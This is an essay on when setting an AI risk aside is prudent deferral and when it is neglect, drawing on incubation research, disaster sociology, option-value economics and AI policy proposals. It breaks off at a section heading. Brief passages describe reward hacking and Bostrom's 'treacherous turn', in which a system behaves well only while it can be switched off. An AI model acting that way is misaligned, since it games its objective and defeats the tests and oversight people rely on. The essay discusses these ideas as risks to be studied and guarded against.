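# When it is sensible to set an AI risk aside, and when it is neglect

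## What it means to set a hard problem aside

In October 2016, a White House report on artificial intelligence concluded that long-term worries about machines more capable than people should have little effect on policy at the time. It advised officials to watch for milestones that would show such machines were getting closer.

Setting a risk aside, or deferring it, means deciding not to act on it now, on the understanding that someone will look at it again. Neglect means leaving a risk unattended with no working arrangement for returning to it in time. As long as nothing goes wrong, an outsider will have trouble telling the two apart, because in both cases no rule changes and nobody spends any money. If a committee promises to revisit a danger but gives the task to nobody, that is neglect, however carefully the promise is worded. A deferral can also turn into neglect years later without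 anyone deciding that it should.

Several terms recur in discussions of the AI risks that panels, governments and companies have deferred. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the systems it covers keep changing. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can, though companies and researchers set different thresholds. Superintelligence means ability far beyond that of the best people in nearly every field. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot correct or stop them. An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI systems, an idea the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1965.

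### Four arrangements

Suppose a county engineer finds a hairline crack in a road bridge and decides not to repair it this year. She can set a review date, a fixed time for looking again, and send an inspector back in April. She can set a trigger, an observable event or measurement that ends the deferral. For example, the county could put a gauge across the crack and close the bridge if the gap passes two millimetres. She can hand the problem to someone else by sending the file to the national highways agency. Or she can drop it without saying so, leaving the crack off next year's list of works with no document to explain why.

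A review date requires only that someone keep to it. No one has to predict what the danger will look like as it grows, which helps when the risk is poorly understood. However, a cracked bridge may fail before the review date. A trigger depends on the bridge's condition instead, but someone has to choose the right measurement, keep taking it, and act when it reaches the set level. If the bridge is weakening from rust inside a pier, a gauge on the crack will show no change.

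Handing a problem to another body can be the best choice when that body knows more or has more power to act. But it also creates a period when the first body has stopped watching the problem and the second has not yet started, and sending a file does not oblige anyone to read it. Dropping a problem without saying so is neglect from the first day. It usually happens without anyone deciding to do it, for example when an official changes post, a committee's mandate lapses, or a new edition of a plan omits a paragraph from the old one.

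A careful engineer would set up both the April inspection and the gauge. Whether she was right to wait at all is a separate question, which depends partly on how fast the bridge could fail compared with how long a repair takes.

### Incubation in problem solving

There is a respectable case that leaving a problem alone can help solve it. The English political scientist Graham Wallas named this effect in *The Art of Thought* (1926). According to The Marginalian (2013), he drew on his own observations and on what famous inventors and polymaths had written about their work. One of them was the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, whose description of his own habits supplied the first three of Wallas's four stages.

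Wallas's first stage is preparation, in which the thinker investigates the problem "in all directions". During the second, incubation, the thinker does not consciously think about the problem. Illumination is the arrival of what Wallas calls the "happy idea", along with the mental events just before it. Verification is checking whether the idea is any good. Wallas also wrote at some length about intimation, a feeling that the answer is near, which some scholars think deserves to be a fifth stage. *Remembering the Stages, Forgetting the Person* (2026) reports that the scheme still circulates as a foundational model of creativity after a hundred years, though most people who cite it know little about Wallas. For deferral, the order of the stages matters most, because deliberate work comes both before and after incubation.

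Psychologists have since tried to measure the effect. *Creativity—the unconscious foundations of the incubation period* describes the most common design. Participants work on a task, take a break, and return to it, and the experimenter compares their results with those of a control group. A well-known example uses the cheap necklace problem. The participant has four chains of three links each and must join them into one closed loop. Opening a link costs two cents, closing one costs three, and the budget is fifteen cents. Nearly everyone starts by joining the chains end to end, which takes four openings and four closings and costs twenty cents. The solution is to take one chain apart completely and use its three links to connect the other three chains.

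*Incubation and interactivity in insight problem solving* describes how the psychologist Silveira tested whether a break helps with this puzzle. She interrupted participants thirteen minutes after they had reached an impasse (for instance, when they closed the loop and found they were over budget) and gave them a short questionnaire. A control group then went straight back to work. The other group left for four hours, then resumed on the same sheet of paper, with their old notes on it. People who take a break from the necklace puzzle after struggling with it solve it more often.

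Experiments of this kind gave conflicting results for a long time. *The Art of Thought* appeared in 1926, but laboratories did not observe the effect reliably until late in the twentieth century, according to a review chapter, *The Past and Future of Research on So-Called Incubation Effects* (2024). Sio and Ormerod's *Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (2009) did the most to settle whether the effect exists. It is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments, and it found a positive effect overall. *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* reports that it covered 117 studies and that the average effect, d, was 0.29. Here d is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. The effect is real but small. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who took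 a break would outscore a randomly chosen person who did not about 58 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

The average conceals a good deal. Sio and Ormerod looked at what made the effect larger or smaller, and three of their findings bear on deferral:

- The kind of problem mattered. Divergent thinking tasks, where the aim is to produce many different ideas, gained more from a break than word puzzles and visual puzzles with one right answer.
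- Longer preparation gave a larger effect. People who had worked on the problem for longer before the break got more out of the break.
- What people did meanwhile mattered too. Filling the break with mentally demanding work shrank the benefit, and with word puzzles an easy task did better than simple rest, which surprised Sio and Ormerod.

Their advice to anyone hoping to use incubation as a practical technique is that the conditions "must be designed with care".

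A later meta-analysis, *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), also found that breaks help. It pooled 195 effect sizes from 52 studies of creative tasks and found a d of 0.393 (95% confidence interval 0.253 to 0.533). This is higher than the 2009 figure, as one might expect, since creative tasks gained most in the earlier analysis. Unlike in that analysis, the mental load of the break made no difference. The kind of cue people received did matter, and results with misleading cues differed from those with helpful or irrelevant ones. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that breaks act on rigid thinking.

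Researchers still disagree about why a break helps, and the answer affects how widely the finding applies. If the mind keeps working on a problem unconsciously, then setting the problem aside is a way of working on it. If a break merely lets people forget a bad idea, it helps only those who had a bad idea in the way. The 2024 review chapter argues firmly for forgetting. On its account, a dominant but wrong response, such as joining the chains end to end, blocks better ones until time or a change of surroundings weakens its hold. The word "incubation" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that something is growing out of sight. The entry for *"Switching On" creativity* in FORRT's public catalogue of replications lends this view some support. It records that Parsons and colleagues in 2025 successfully repeated a 2017 experiment in which people who kept switching between tasks became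 more creative, apparently because they were less fixed on one approach. *Creativity—the unconscious foundations of the incubation period* leaves more room for unconscious work, but concedes that the factors known to enlarge or shrink the effect cannot settle which explanation is right.

A third popular explanation, that letting the mind wander during the break helps, is less well supported. It rests largely on a 2012 experiment by Baird and colleagues. Participants listed unusual uses for a common object such as a brick, spent an interval on an easy digit task, a hard digit task or rest, and then listed uses again. Another group had no interval. The easy-task group reported more mind wandering than the hard-task group and afterwards did better than all the others. Murray, Liang and colleagues, in *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?*, ran two studies with 443 people and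 found no such benefit. But their first study is limited as a test of breaks, because participants knew the brick question was coming and did fifteen minutes of the digit task before attempting it, so they had no earlier effort to return to. McDaniel, Habibi and Kaplan (2025), in *Mind wandering during creative incubation predicts increases in creative performance*, reported a link between mind wandering and improvement in a preregistered study of fiction writing. Whether mind wandering explains the benefit of a break is unsettled, but two large reviews have found that the benefit itself exists and is modest.

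Applied to a government or a company, this evidence supports a fairly narrow claim. A group that has worked hard on a problem and got stuck, perhaps because it framed the problem poorly, may do better after a pause, provided that it comes back. Some early thinking about AI risk may well have been stuck in that way. But the experiments had features that a deferred risk often lacks.

The 2009 analysis found that prior work on a problem increases the benefit of setting it aside, but prior work is not strictly necessary. *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* also cites a meta-analysis of 92 decision studies in which people took the break immediately after reading the problem, and the average effect was still positive, at 0.224 on a scale much like d. But those people had read the whole problem before they set it aside, and an agency that files a risk under "long-term" after one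 meeting may not have seen the whole problem.

In incubation experiments, the experimenter also ends the break and gives the problem back, so every participant has in effect a review date and someone to enforce it. These experiments don't measure how many people would have returned to the necklace problem on their own after five years.

Most of the evidence also comes from individuals working alone. Researchers have started to study groups, and *Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation* deals with people producing ideas together. However, the experiment it describes in most detail had individuals write down ideas, some for 36 minutes without a pause and others for 30 minutes with 6 minutes of rest spread among them. Those who rested had more ideas in the last ten minutes. These conditions are very different from those in a ministry,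 where one group may set a problem aside and another may return to it.

The most important difference is that an AI risk can grow while people are thinking about something else. The necklace problem is as hard after four hours as it was before, and nobody suffers in the meantime.

### Disaster incubation

The British sociologist Barry Turner used the same word, incubation, to mean nearly the opposite. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he compared the public inquiries into three British disasters: the slide of a coal tip at Aberfan, a collision at the Hixon level crossing and the fire at the Summerland leisure centre. His book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) extended the work to eleven years of British inquiries. He wanted to know how large organisations staffed by competent people could be surprised by dangers that had been visible for years. *Disaster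 Incubation*, an essay for a meeting on schools and crisis management, explains that he coined the phrase to suggest that disasters arise from cognitive and social causes that interact.

Turner described a sequence of six stages. The retrospective *Barry Turner: The Under-Acknowledged Safety Pioneer* sets them out with long quotations. The Aberfan disaster is an example of how these stages unfold.

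At the start, everyone regards the situation as normal, and there are accepted beliefs about what is dangerous and precautions to match. People in the South Wales coalfield knew that mining was dangerous, but they associated the danger with work underground. Hardly anyone in authority saw the tips, the heaps of waste rock on the hillsides, as a threat to life, and mine safety law barely covered them.

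Next comes the incubation period, when events that do not fit the accepted beliefs pile up, and people either miss them or misread them. At Aberfan, each such event was recorded and explained separately. A tip a few miles from the village slid in 1939, and one of the tips above it slid in 1944. In 1958 the National Coal Board, which ran the mines, began a new tip, number 7, on ground with springs beneath it, and part of that tip slid in 1963. The same year, an engineer at the borough council wrote to complain of coal slurry on the hillside behind the village school.

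A precipitating event then exposes what has built up. On the morning of 21 October 1966, after heavy rain, the saturated tip gave way. The onset follows directly. The waste ran down into the village and engulfed the school, killing 144 people, 116 of them children. During rescue and salvage, people make quick, improvised changes to what they believe, enough to deal with the emergency. At Aberfan, miners came up from the pit to dig. In the last stage, a fuller cultural readjustment, an inquiry reports and people bring their beliefs and precautions into line with what has happened. A tribunal reported on Aberfan in 1967, and Parliament passed an act on the safety of tips in 1969.

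Turner gave four kinds of reason why people miss the signs of the second stage. First, they hold rigid assumptions about where danger lies, focus on a lesser problem that hides a greater one, and disregard complaints from outsiders. Second, information is hard to handle in a complicated situation with many parties. Third, precautions fall out of date or people don't know about them, so no one points out violations. Fourth, people are reluctant to fear the worst, so they play down a danger even as it emerges. Aberfan had most of these. The borough's complaint came from outside the industry, and it was about slurry, a nuisance that drew attention away from the stability of the whole heap. Responsibility was spread among the Coal Board, the mineworkers' union, the mines inspectorate, the council and its planning committee.

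On a strict reading, a deferred risk is not an incubating disaster. *Barry Turner* quotes his rule that the incubation network includes only events that people fail to perceive or misperceive. If the only cause is a poor response to a warning that people recognised, he would call the result an accident. A panel that defers a risk has recognised it, but changes in the risk since the panel last looked can still incubate, so Turner's four reasons bear on how the panel arranges to revisit it. A trigger depends heavily on the beliefs of the people who write it. If a committee of mining engineers at Aberfan had been asked in 1960 to name the signs of growing danger, it would very likely have listed gas readings and roof falls, and would have gone on finding nothing alarming. A handover adds another party when information is already being passed on poorly. A review date is more reliable because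 someone has to look whether or not anything seems wrong, though the reviewer may bring the same assumptions as last time.

Turner also observed that powerful organisations can specify which hazards they recognise and set the precautions they think necessary, and that people who see a different danger have to argue against an official definition. Political scientists have their own theories about who gets to put a danger on the agenda.

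The weakest part of the theory is its last stage, in which organisations are supposed to learn from an inquiry. Elliott tested this on British football in *Organisational Learning From Crisis*. Crowds suffered disasters at Bolton in 1946, at Ibrox in 1971, and at Bradford and Heysel in 1985, and Elliott argued that clubs changed their working habits little after any of them. If that is right, even a catastrophe does not reliably bring a neglected risk back to attention, and organisations that plan to learn from the first serious accident will often fail to do so.

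Charles Perrow, the American sociologist who wrote *Normal Accidents*, raised a more basic objection. Accident investigations examine only the systems that failed and leave out those with the same features that did not. Ignored letters and scattered responsibility look damning in a tribunal's report, but they must also exist in many places where no disaster follows. Turner himself warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight. His work is good evidence of how a danger can grow unseen inside a competent organisation, but much weaker evidence of how often that happens. An official with forty possible dangers to consider and money to deal with three cannot conclude from Aberfan that all forty are urgent. She has to leave most of them for later and needs a way to decide which can wait.

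## The argument for waiting and the conditions it needs

The economist Robin Hanson would tell that official to leave a danger alone until she can see in some detail how it would arise. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* applies this advice to AI. His case is hard to dismiss because he accepts that people might lose control of some AI systems, but he doubts that anyone gains much by working on the problem early.

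### Knowledge and money

Hanson assumes that AI will develop like earlier broad technologies, such as energy and transport, with many firms selling similar systems at similar prices, the systems improving gradually, and people dealing with most problems as they appear. On this assumption, AI systems will mostly hurt people in roles where people already hurt each other, such as employer or soldier, and competition will limit the harm much as it does now. A taxi firm whose scheduling AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers would quickly notice and replace it. An AI in charge of a whole firm or an army could do more damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But owners and governments already face the risk of coups by human managers and generals, and Hanson thinks the usual safeguards, plus liability insurance for bystanders, are mostly enough.

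He argues that people have usually controlled a system by knowing in detail how it works, and that nobody has that knowledge of a system that does not exist yet. Critics of early safety research have made the same point by imagining Alan Turing trying to solve computer hacking in 1945. He might have advised people to keep their punch cards in a locked box.

The second part of the argument is that money invested now will pay for more analysis later than it would buy today. According to the philosopher Toby Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), at a real return of a few percent a year, the same money buys twice as much labour after two or three decades.

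All of this depends on progress not being what Hanson calls lumpy, meaning that it comes in a few large jumps, so that one team's system could suddenly overtake everyone else's. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom both expect advances toward general AI to be lumpier than those in most technologies. Hanson replies that jumps are common in small fields but average out over wide ones, and that "mental tasks" is an even wider field than energy or transport. He does not mind small groups studying unlikely scenarios on small budgets, but he is puzzled by people who reject the sudden-jump story and still call AI risk urgent. He asks why early work on controlling AI would be especially valuable if its progress is not unusually lumpy.

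Both parts of the argument have limits. The point about money holds only if someone invests the money and later spends it on the same risk. A ministry that declines to fund AI safety research this year spends the money on something else rather than saving it for AI safety.

The point about knowledge was most persuasive when nobody could say what an advanced AI system would look like. Once companies have built systems that do real work, engineers can study the detail Hanson wanted to wait for, and by his own reasoning they should then start work. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) reports an argument by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that safety research has become much more productive now that researchers can work with today's models. If Amodei is right, some of the waiting was useful, but the main reason to keep waiting has weakened. However, Gan also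 points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

### Answers from those who wanted to start early

Hanson had been making versions of this argument for years, and supporters of early research had published answers by 2015. They agreed that nobody could write control software for a machine decades away, but they thought some problems would arise under almost any design. For example, a system that learns from rewards may find a way to get the reward without doing the task, much as some people with electrodes in the reward centres of their brains have become obsessed with stimulating themselves. Researchers could study this problem in 2015 while knowing little about later machines, and their work would apply if those machines learned from rewards. Many of them do, so studying the problem early was a good bet.

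A more troubling answer is that detailed knowledge of early systems could mislead. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well as long as people can switch it off and changes its behaviour once they cannot. The weaker system would then pass its tests because it could still be switched off, and more tests of the same sort would not reveal the problem. Hanson's method of learning from concrete cases works for taxi scheduling because failures are easy to see when passengers are left without a ride.

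Supporters of early work also worried that there would be too little time for research. If AI went from human level to far beyond it in days or months, nobody could do decades of research in between. Even a slow transition might not leave long enough. Pascal's wager raises the question of how to treat tiny chances of enormous rewards, and philosophers have discussed it for more than three centuries without agreeing on a general solution. In 2015, surveys of AI researchers put human-level AI about 25 years away.

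These answers do not fully refute Hanson. The worry about a very fast transition assumes the jump that he considers unlikely, and although observation of early systems can mislead, so can theory written before there are any systems to observe. But the answers do show that his conclusion holds only if the danger gives reliable signs and grows slowly enough for people to use them.

### Which work can wait

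Ord gives the fullest account of what to postpone. He starts with an argument similar to Hanson's, that the further away a danger is, the less people can tell about its form, its likelihood and the best way to tackle it. Someone who spent a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer might then learn that AI was not the main danger, that policy mattered more than research, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later.

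Other work is worth more the earlier people do it. Ord describes four cases:

- Course setting means finding out which direction to take. If a movement is training the wrong specialists, it loses more the longer it carries on.
- Self-improvement gives a person or an organisation a lasting ability. A university degree is more useful at the start of a career than at the end.
- Growth increases the labour available later. Ord suggests that an hour spent early on recruiting people to a cause could produce a hundred hours of later work.
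- Serial depth is the need to do things in order, as builders must finish one storey before starting the next. If a solution needs a long series of discoveries, hiring more people in the last year will not make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about the importance of this one.

He thought that labour spent on growth or on finding a better direction could plausibly be worth ten times as much as other labour. So a panel that is right to postpone a detailed technical fix can still be wrong to postpone training the people who would make it.

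Ord later added a reason, which he got from Owen Cotton-Barratt, for doing some specific work early. Nobody knows when the danger will arrive. If it arrives soon, few people will have worked on it by then, so each extra hour of work will have counted for more. Some early research is therefore worth doing as a hedge, even if the danger will probably come late.

Ord's advice made sense when he gave it. He relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate was a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years ahead. For the next decade, he recommended giving more weight to general preparation, then moving toward research on specific risks. That decade ended in 2024, so anyone who cites him now as a reason to postpone specific research on AI has to explain why his timetable should be pushed back. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*,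 Ord still considers the timing of transformative AI deeply uncertain, but he argues that people can plan for this uncertainty without waiting for it to be resolved.

### Option value and irreversibility

Economists came to the question of timing by asking when to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, took up a complaint that studies of pollution treated uncertain damage as certain. They showed that when development is permanent and people will know more later, leaving the land alone has an extra value that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out. Claude Henry published the same idea that year.

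Suppose a government can flood a valley to make a reservoir now, or leave it wild and decide in ten years. Over the first decade, flooding is worth 1 more than leaving the valley wild. Over the second, it is equally likely to be worth 4 more or 4 less, and the government will know which by the time that decade starts. Flooding now is therefore worth 1 on average, since the second decade's possible gain and loss cancel out. A planner who forgets that she will learn something values waiting at 0 and floods the valley. But if she waits, she can flood it only if the reservoir turns out to be worth more, so waiting is worth 2 on average and is better than flooding now.

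The result depends on the flood being permanent. If engineers could drain the reservoir and restore the valley at no cost, the government should flood the valley immediately. It would collect 1 in the first decade and could still choose freely in the second, for a total of 3.

Economists use "quasi-option value" for the gain from being able to learn before committing, which is 2 in the valley. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who wrote about business investment, use "option value" for something slightly different. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two are related, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) gives the exact relation. The quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who preserves the land. Dixit and Pindyck's value is the net gain from preserving it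 when learning will follow, which in the valley is 2 minus 1, or 1.

Caution is not always right. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that advises governments on economic policy, notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that spending can be as irreversible as damage. Its example is a fishing fleet, because the boats are hard to convert to another use. Option value therefore favours early restraint when the harm cannot be undone, and delay when the money cannot be recovered. Delay has option value only if people can learn something in the meantime.

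This is why the same theory appears on both sides of the argument over AI. *The Value of Waiting*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, uses it to argue against passing AI bills early, because legislators who wait keep the freedom to respond once they see where problems arise. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply similar reasoning to the technology itself. They find that when society can learn about the risks over time, it should adopt the technology slowly at first and speed up later. The two sides disagree mostly about which mistake is harder to reverse. Legislatures can repeal a bad law, though with difficulty, but they cannot undo a permanent loss of control over AI. However, a law passed too early is certain to impose costs, while the catastrophe may never happen.

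The speed of learning matters too. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a climate exercise in which waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action has the advantage when people learn slowly and the climate could tip quickly.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes David Collingridge on the dilemma of controlling technology: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, change has often become slow and expensive. Collingridge did not think the dilemma was hopeless. Writers on AI policy now discuss a closely related problem, the evidence dilemma, which is the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late.

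### A worked example

A small calculation shows how much the argument for waiting depends on warning. The numbers are illustrative and do not estimate any actual AI risk. Let p = 0.1 be the chance that a risk is real, L = 100 the loss if it is real and nobody responds in time, and C = 1 the cost of a full response. Let w be the chance that a recognised warning leaves enough time to respond.

Someone who acts now pays 1, whether or not the risk was real. Someone who waits pays nothing if the risk is not real. If it is real, she pays C when the warning comes in time and loses L when it does not. Her expected cost is:

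p[wC + (1 − w)L]

A third choice is to spend 0.2 on preparation, such as training staff or drafting emergency rules, which raises w from 0.8 to 0.97.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 1 | 1 |
| Wait, with w = 0.95 | 0.1 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100) | 0.595 |
| Wait, with w = 0.8 | 0.1 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 100) | 2.08 |
| Prepare, raising w from 0.8 to 0.97 | 0.2 + 0.1 × (0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 100) | about 0.60 |

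Waiting costs less than acting only if w, the chance of a timely warning, is above about 0.91. If that chance is four in five, waiting costs twice as much as acting. Preparing while waiting is better than either acting now or waiting unprepared, because preparation raises w by 17 percentage points at a cost of only 0.2, and each point saves about 0.1.

Hanson's two points make little difference in this example. Suppose waiting cuts the cost of the response from 1 to 0.1. With w at 0.8, the expected cost of waiting falls only from 2.08 to 2.01, because nearly all of that cost comes from cases where the warning is late.

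The argument about knowledge matters a great deal because early work may fail. Suppose work done now has a one-in-ten chance of being the right work, and that people fall back on waiting for a warning if it fails. Acting now then comes to 1 + 0.9 × 2.08, or 2.87, compared with 2.08 for waiting. Acting early is better only if it has at least a 48 percent chance of working. Hanson and Ord could both be right about highly specific technical research but wrong about measures likely to help whatever form the danger takes.

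The basic model leaves out false alarms and partial responses. If a fifth of the risks that are not real also set off a full response, the expected loss from waiting rises by 0.18. False alarms may also lower w by making people slower to believe the next warning. With partial responses, a late warning might still allow people to cut a loss of 100 to 30, which would favour waiting. A government can also take a cheap measure now and a more expensive one later.

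Disagreement over p is the hardest omission to fix. With the other numbers unchanged, waiting has the lowest expected loss if p is below about 1.2 percent, preparing does if p is between about 1.2 and 20 percent, and acting now does if p is higher. People whose estimates of a risk differ by a factor of ten can therefore still agree to prepare for it. But someone who thinks catastrophe is likely has no reason to accept preparation as a substitute for action.

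### Five conditions

The following conditions come from these arguments, and a sensible deferral meets all of them.

1. Later work will be more productive than work done now. This is likely when people do not yet know what form the danger will take. It is much less likely for training experts or building an agency, which take years however much anyone knows. In its most ambitious form, this condition relies on future AI systems doing the safety work themselves.

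2. A warning will come, and people will recognise it. A danger that grows steadily in something people already measure is a good candidate for deferral. A treacherous turn would give no honest warning. At Aberfan the warnings came, but nobody in authority recognised them.

3. The warning time is longer than the lead time. If an agency needs three years to write and enforce a rule, and a danger goes from visible to severe in one year, then even a perfect warning comes two years too late. People can improve matters by detecting the danger earlier or by preparing to respond faster.

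4. Delay closes no option for good. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot recall the copies. A country can also lose an option in duller ways, by letting its experts leave or by passing a law that forbids later regulation.

5. Someone is responsible for returning to the risk. That person or office needs a date or a trigger, and also enough authority to act on what it finds. Otherwise a clear warning may arrive and find nobody whose job it is to respond.

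In the example, w has to cover every step from the first sign of danger to a working response. The warning must come, people must recognise it, enough time must remain, and somebody must act. If each step has a 95 percent chance of succeeding once the previous one has, the chance that all four succeed is only about 81 percent, well below the 91 percent that waiting requires. To reach 91 percent, each step would need a chance of almost 98 percent.

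Research on business decisions supports a similarly strict test. Managers often call a delayed decision an option, but *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how firms adopt AI, cites a warning by Adner and Levinthal that many such decisions do not qualify. To qualify, the firm needs a credible right to act later, a limit on what it can lose meanwhile, and a real decision at the end. A catastrophic AI risk fails the second requirement if nothing limits the loss while people wait. The same model treats a small pilot as a third choice besides committing and waiting, and the pilot is worthwhile only if it changes what the firm can do when it decides. Government preparation has value for the same reason, so a working group raises w only if its report leaves the government better able to respond.

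### Preparing without regulating

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes a policy that resembles the preparation row of the table. Winter and Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They assume that AI could bring a change on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what powers or dangers such systems will have, that a technology with major military uses will need some government oversight, and that institutions able to provide it take years to build.

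The proposal treats the first condition much as Ord does, by separating what should wait from what should not. Detailed rules can wait, because governments predict technology badly. The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run reportedly cost less than $6 million. The governor had vetoed the bill, but if he had signed it, legislators would have needed a new law to change the threshold. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set and revise such definitions.

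Hiring staff and gathering information, by contrast, cannot be put off. Many of the essay's measures make it more likely that a warning will come and be recognised. Companies would report test results to the government, outside auditors would check their safety policies, and employees could disclose serious dangers without losing their jobs. Much of this would take little effort. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required roughly five companies to send one email each every few months. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the rule never took effect. Other measures shorten the lead time, such as hiring more experts than current work requires and keeping a reserve of industry specialists for emergencies. The essay also suggests rules that take effect only when a specified event occurs, so that legislators do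 much of the arguing in advance.

Winter and Bullock make two proposals that protect options directly. They want stronger security at AI companies, since a government cannot control how people use a model that a foreign power has already stolen. They also oppose banning state AI laws before a federal law exists. Congress considered a ten-year ban in 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Because Congress passes few laws (27 in 2023), Winter and Bullock expect such a ban would be hard to reverse and little federal AI legislation would follow.

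The plan is weakest on the fifth condition. It would put people in place who can act, but they would act only when "the appropriate authorities decide that action is needed". Those authorities may disagree, or may have strong reasons to ignore the risk. The law could require a named agency to report each year on whether it is time to act, and require the legislature to respond. This would fit the plan well and cost very little.

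Winter and Bullock also argue that governments should be willing to spend an almost unlimited amount on preparation. In the worked example, however, preparation is worthwhile only up to a cost of about 0.6, because beyond that it is cheaper to make the full response at once. Their claim therefore depends on a full response now being extremely costly. They think it would be, because they believe early restrictions would sacrifice large benefits and leave authoritarian states to continue the research. Someone who thinks restrictions would cost less, or that catastrophe is more likely, can accept every measure in the essay and still consider them inadequate. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may stop being enough if serious dangers appear.

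Because a stronger government might misuse its strength, the plan leaves out the broader emergency powers that much earlier writing on AI policy favoured. This weakens the plan by its own standard, since emergency powers would shorten the lead time more than almost any other measure.

### Slowing the technology while people learn

Hanson would postpone safety work while AI development continues. Some economists have instead studied what happens if a government slows development while people learn about its dangers. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down, and a regulator who may know less than the firm. The technology is either good or bad for society, and at first nobody is sure which. People can learn by scaling it up, but this may reveal a danger only after they have created it.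 They can also learn by waiting at the current scale, which delays the benefits.

The best policy in this model is a cap on the technology's scale at each date, which the regulator resets as it learns more. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this an adaptive speed limit, and they prove that no other policy has a better worst case across everything the firm might privately know and a wide range of possible motives. The proof depends on why a firm would stay below the cap. It does so to keep its options open in case bad news arrives, and that caution does not leave society worse off.

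In the model, the cap is useful because scaling up is irreversible, which closely fits the fourth condition. The model also qualifies the first condition. In an extension, people can find remedies that make a bad technology safe, but remedies become no easier to find as the technology grows, and may become harder. Safety work may therefore be less productive if it is left until later while development goes ahead. On the fifth condition, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator will always have good reason to keep applying the speed limit, so it need not bind itself in advance. But they assume that the regulator looks at the new information in every period, and an actual agency may not do so even if it has the right incentives.

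In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a related two-stage policy. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system at once or must test it in a restricted setting, and then uses the test results to approve or withdraw it. They find that taxing the expected harm works less well, partly because the regulator cannot observe developers' beliefs about the risk. Their scheme relies on the test revealing the danger while withdrawal is still possible, so it needs the second and fourth conditions as much as Hanson's argument does.

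Gan asks when safety research should happen if nobody knows how productive it is. He considers two promises a regulator might make: a ceiling on the monthly chance of catastrophe, and a deadline that limits how far AI development may fall behind its full-speed schedule. His numbers are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements. In his scenario, if nobody did safety research, the most capable model would pose about 57 times the risk the ceiling allows. Even if the model's developer gave all its computing power to safety, each halving of that risk would take 2.9 months, and it would need nearly six halvings, or about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 for delay.

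One way to keep both promises is to do safety research first and then repeat the original development path. The company's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so repeating the path later takes a smaller share of it. If that power doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which frees the rest for safety and customers. Gan acknowledges a case for doing the research later, when better models may make it more productive. But waiting leaves no protection against the dangers that come first, and a late pause cannot undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

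In this scenario, how much customers lose for the sake of safety depends heavily on what the regulator knows about the productivity of safety research. If the regulator has only the minimum assurance about productivity that the plan needs, customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, and the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. If the regulator can rely on the higher productivity that Gan takes as his central case, the plan can limit that loss to 4.1 percent. The case for postponing the measurement of how well safety research works is therefore weak, because every later decision about how long to wait depends on the result.

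## Two earlier risks put under watch, climate change and asteroids

The US government had to decide whether to wait on climate change in the early 1980s and on asteroids in the 1990s. Scientists had recognised both dangers and expected neither to do serious harm for decades. In both cases officials mostly chose to study and watch. Since then, the climate has warmed about as much as the scientists forecast, and yearly emissions have doubled. Astronomers have found nearly all the largest asteroids near Earth, and none of those is on course to hit it in the next hundred years.

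### The warning of 1979

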